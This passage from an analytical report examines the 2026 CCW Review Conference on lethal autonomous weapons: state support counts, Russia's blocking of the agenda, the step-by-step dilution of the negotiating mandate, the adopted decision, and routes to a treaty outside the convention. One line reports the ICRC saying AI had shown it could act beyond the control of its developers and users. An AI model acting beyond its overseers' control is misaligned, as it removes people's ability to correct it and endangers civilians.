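| 76 states, 70 of them parties to the convention | Readiness to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft text | No |
| 98 states | Support at the mid-point of the Review Conference | Yes |
| 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions | Votes on a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee on 29 October | No |

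The figures of 130 and 76 come from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This monitoring project, part of Stop Killer Robots, had counted 46 states ready to negotiate on the draft text by the end of 2025. It added 26 after the March session and four in September. Some of the 76 had never explicitly supported a binding instrument. The states endorsed versions of the text that predate the final week's deletions, so the count of 76 does not directly measure support for the elements the group adopted. Several supporters, including Brazil and Norway, said afterwards that the weaker version was still a good enough basis for negotiations.

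The figure of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. It is probably lower than 130 because it covers one conference, while the 130 built up over years and includes states outside the convention.

The First Committee deals with disarmament, and every UN member can vote in it. Its resolution called on the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on LAWS. It received 163 votes in favour. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. A government could vote for the resolution and still prefer voluntary guidelines to a treaty.

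Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, told Edwards that about a dozen states opposed a binding instrument, so the five votes against do not measure opposition to a treaty either. Opponents were also active in the detailed talks. Of the 26 states that spoke most often at the expert group's March session, Automated Decision Research classed eight as not supporting a binding instrument, 13 as supporting one and five as undeclared.

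Resolutions from the First Committee go to the full General Assembly for a second vote. The Assembly adopted its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) on 1 December that year by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. News outlets do not appear to have reported a full Assembly vote on the 2026 resolution by early December, so the 163 to 5 result is from the committee vote only.

The 70 states parties that said they were ready to negotiate on the group's text may matter most for the convention itself, because they are a majority of its 128 parties. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out that under Article 8, any state party can propose a protocol, and the UN Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties, currently 65, agree. Panama suggested in September that states explore this route. However, the 70 had not said they would convene a conference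 over American and Russian objections. Even if they did, a single opponent could still block the protocol's adoption because the convention's practice is to decide by consensus.

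## What the Review Conference decided in November 2026

### The dispute over observers

On 12 and 13 November, just before the Review Conference, the parties to the protocols on explosive remnants and on mines held their annual meetings in Geneva. Russia raised its first objection there, about observers rather than autonomous weapons. Russia refused to accept an agenda, rules of procedure or a programme of work unless the meetings restricted when observers could speak, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda.

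Russia's proposed restriction on observers would have affected campaign groups too, but Russia was aiming at the European Union. The EU has attended as an observer since the first Review Conference in 1995, and in recent years has often used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any state party complained that a speaker had broken these conditions, the whole slot would have to stop. Ireland, which held the EU Council presidency, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and Germany argued that it would undercut the powers of the conference president. The United States, Britain and Panama also objected.

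Russia blocked the Review Conference's agenda on 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Nihon Jiji Shimbun, working from the final document posted by the UN's disarmament office, reports that states therefore could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were operating, which is the main purpose of a Review Conference. They also failed to agree on the preamble to their final declaration. The document does not name the states that objected or give their reasons.

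Work on autonomous weapons went ahead anyway, much of it behind closed doors. By Tuesday Pakistan was telling the conference that the convention's credibility depended on one decision. A Review Conference can apparently take decisions without an agenda if nobody objects, but it has very few other options if somebody does. The rules of procedure had let states settle a few matters by vote in 2011, but in 2026 the rules themselves were in dispute. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, had warned that a system requiring everyone's agreement is "vulnerable to strategic exploitation", because anyone who withholds agreement gains disproportionate leverage.

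### How the mandate changed during the week

At the start of the week, a clear majority of states supported Schialer's draft mandate for a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states backed the more ambitious one-year deadline. The table shows, stage by stage, how the wording changed in the closed meetings, according to Løvold.

| Time | Wording of the draft |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | "Negotiate" a legally binding "protocol" |
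| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A "protocol" |
| Later that night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" |
| Later still | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
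| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The Thursday alternatives stood in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. One of them, "consider and formulate", repeated the wording of the 2023 mandate, which Automated Decision Research quotes, so it would have given the group much the same task that it had just completed. States also argued over the purpose of a new text. The draft came to suggest that the text would mainly "clarify" existing law or "codify" it (write down as agreed rules what the law already requires), with new rules only "where necessary".

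The "framework protocol" puzzled delegates, since the convention is already a framework with protocols attached. But as a protocol, it would have bound the states that accepted it. Supporters of a treaty gave up on a binding protocol in stages during the night. The "presumption of a protocol" was probably the last version that favoured them, because it would have made a binding text the default. Opponents would have had to argue for something else, but the phrase was removed, which left the draft with no default.

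The loss of the word "protocol" mattered more in Geneva than the last change, from "negotiate" to "elaborate", which Løvold's report emphasizes. Løvold also notes that "protocol" had gone before 2:00. States have written treaties under the weaker verb. In 2019, on a proposal from Russia, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty in 2024. That committee's mandate, however, named a convention as the product.

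Russia reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", even though the convention's full title refers to "Prohibitions or Restrictions" on the use of certain weapons. Removing the phrase does not stop the expert group from drafting prohibitions, and the September elements still contain some, but a state that wants none can say that the group was not instructed to write any.

The sequence of drafts comes from one reporter's account of meetings closed to the public. The reporter, Løvold, publishes with Lex International and openly favours a treaty. Parts of the account are hearsay, such as the claim that Russia's head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

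Other outlets give the same broad account. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) appeared on the Friday afternoon, while the talks continued. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, says that an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections and ended just before five in the morning. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

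The American role is harder to establish. Løvold's headline blames both Russia and the United States, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the diluted agreement to opposition from both. But in Løvold's account, the objections in the final hours came from Russia. The United States had argued in writing against binding rules, but because decisions required consensus, it could stay quiet while Russia objected. It is unknown whether the United States would have accepted "negotiate" if Russia had.

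### The adopted decision

States adopted the final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, with oral amendments. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, it tells the expert group to draft an instrument by consensus but leaves open what kind of instrument it will be. The instrument is to specify which principles and requirements of international humanitarian law apply to lethal autonomous weapons systems, and how states should implement them. The group must examine how existing law applies, what measures would help states to implement it, and whether the law needs to be codified and developed further.

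The decision gives the future instrument a subject and a purpose, so Løvold's description of it as having "no clear content" seems too harsh. But governments that want new prohibitions and those that want a handbook on existing law could both read the wording as supporting their aim, which is presumably why both accepted it.

The conference also formally endorsed the September elements, and the group is to build the instrument on them, though the endorsement does not make them binding. The elements no longer contain the ban on using LAWS whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited. A state that wants to restore the ban will need everyone's agreement, whereas in December 2025 it only had to defend wording that was already in the draft.

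The group must report to the states parties' annual meeting in 2028 and recommend a legal nature and form for the instrument, including whether the states parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. It will meet in Geneva for ten days a year. Its 2027 sessions run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and its chair will then brief the annual meeting of 10 to 12 November. The conference put the cost of ten days of meetings at $348,700 and added one full-time post to the small unit that supports the convention.

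| | 2023 mandate | 2026 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" | "Elaborate" the instrument itself |
| Legal form | Left open | Left open, but the group must recommend one |
| Final report | Review Conference of 2026 | Annual meeting of 2028 |
| Meeting time | Ten days a year for three years | Ten days a year for two years |
| Method | Consensus | Consensus |

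The decision combines proposals from both sides. It uses Schialer's deadline and the American figure of ten days a year. The group therefore has twenty days to write a complete instrument, after taking thirty to write the elements. The United States did not get the explicitly voluntary text it had proposed, nor a first version as late as 2029. Russia, which had asked in September for the group to continue as a forum for discussion, now has to take part in drafting, at least formally.

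The duty to recommend a legal form is the main advance on 2023. In den Bosch could tell states that a binding instrument lay outside the group's mandate, but the next chair will not be able to. The duty is still weak, because the group adopts its report by consensus and a state that opposes a protocol can block any recommendation for one. Even if the group did recommend a protocol, the same state could object again when the states parties came to adopt it in 2028. If states cannot agree on the form, the text will remain a draft, which leaves opponents of a protocol no worse off.

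The order of work may also affect what the group writes. Delegations will draft rules without knowing whether those rules will bind them, and cautious governments will probably treat each sentence as though it might. The September dispute over the word "shall" was an early example. Norway and Switzerland had suggested combining a protocol with voluntary guidance, which might ease the problem, and the decision does not rule this out.

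### Progress or a missed opportunity

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, welcomed the mandate as "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces the ministry's statement below a much less enthusiastic report from the Swiss broadcaster swissinfo. Nihon Jiji Shimbun also sees some progress because the group will now write an instrument and not just its elements.

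The ICRC (2026) called the result a missed opportunity and regretted that the conference had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. It added that AI had shown it could act beyond the control of its developers and users, and again urged states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. It was encouraged that the overwhelming majority of speakers had favoured negotiations.

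Campaigners criticised the decision more bluntly. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said that armed forces were already using this technology on the battlefield and that delay put civilians at risk. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, called the decision "an empty agreement". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, said it cast doubt on "the viability of the current negotiating framework".

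Much of this disagreement arises because the decision is an advance on the 2023 mandate but a clear retreat from Schialer's draft. The critics have the stronger argument on the point that matters most to them, because nothing in the decision makes it harder for Russia or the United States to block a binding protocol in 2028 than it was in 2026. Whether the decision counts as progress depends on whether two years of drafting can change a government's mind, and the history of the laser ban suggests that outside pressure does more.

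### Other routes to a treaty

Løvold concluded that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Some people had already said this before the conference met. On 14 November Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, told Norwegian radio that she would be very surprised if Russia and the United States accepted legal limits in the CCW. She urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" like those that led to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

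**A treaty among willing states.** The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions both grew out of disappointment with the CCW. In October 1996, months after the convention's parties tightened the rules on mines but declined to ban them, Canada invited governments to conclude a ban within about a year, and they signed one in December 1997. Cluster munitions are an even closer precedent. The Review Conference of November 2006 agreed only to further expert discussion of them, Norway immediately announced a separate process, and states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008.

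Governments that negotiated a stand-alone treaty could include the ICRC's two missing rules, and no opponent could stop them. But the major military powers would stay out, probably for decades. The governments that joined might also take on heavier obligations than a CCW protocol would impose. Parties to the landmine and cluster munition treaties promise "never under any circumstances" to use those weapons, even against an enemy that has not joined. Japan's worry about neighbours that stay outside would therefore be more justified under a stand-alone treaty than under a CCW protocol.

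Defining the weapons is also a practical difficulty. A mine is a recognisable object, and everyone knew what the mine ban covered. States have worked for years on a definition of LAWS, and the latest version still leaves it unclear whether some radar-hunting munitions are covered. A group of like-minded governments would have to settle the same questions, though it could do so faster.

The UN General Assembly could set up negotiations by majority vote, with every UN member entitled to take part. It can also adopt a text that a few states have blocked elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. China abstained and joined seven years later. The United States signed but never ratified, and Russia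 has not signed.

Supporters could follow that precedent in 2028 if the protocol is blocked, using whatever the expert group has drafted by then. The Assembly's process would have more legitimacy than a treaty launched by a few governments and could include countries that have never joined the CCW, but it would also draw in many states that prefer a weaker text. The October resolution does not guarantee a majority for moving the talks, because it called on the CCW's own parties to negotiate, and some supporters of a treaty, such as South Africa, oppose the move.

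A proposal under Article 8 would keep the subject inside the convention, and supporters could make one without waiting for the expert group's report. If 65 parties agreed to a negotiating conference, Russia could not stop it from opening. Stop Killer Robots notes that the conference would be open to all states.

The difficulty would be adopting the protocol at the end, which by practice would require consensus. Supporters could try to write voting into the conference's rules of procedure, but the conference would first have to adopt those rules, and the Review Conference was unable to adopt any in November.
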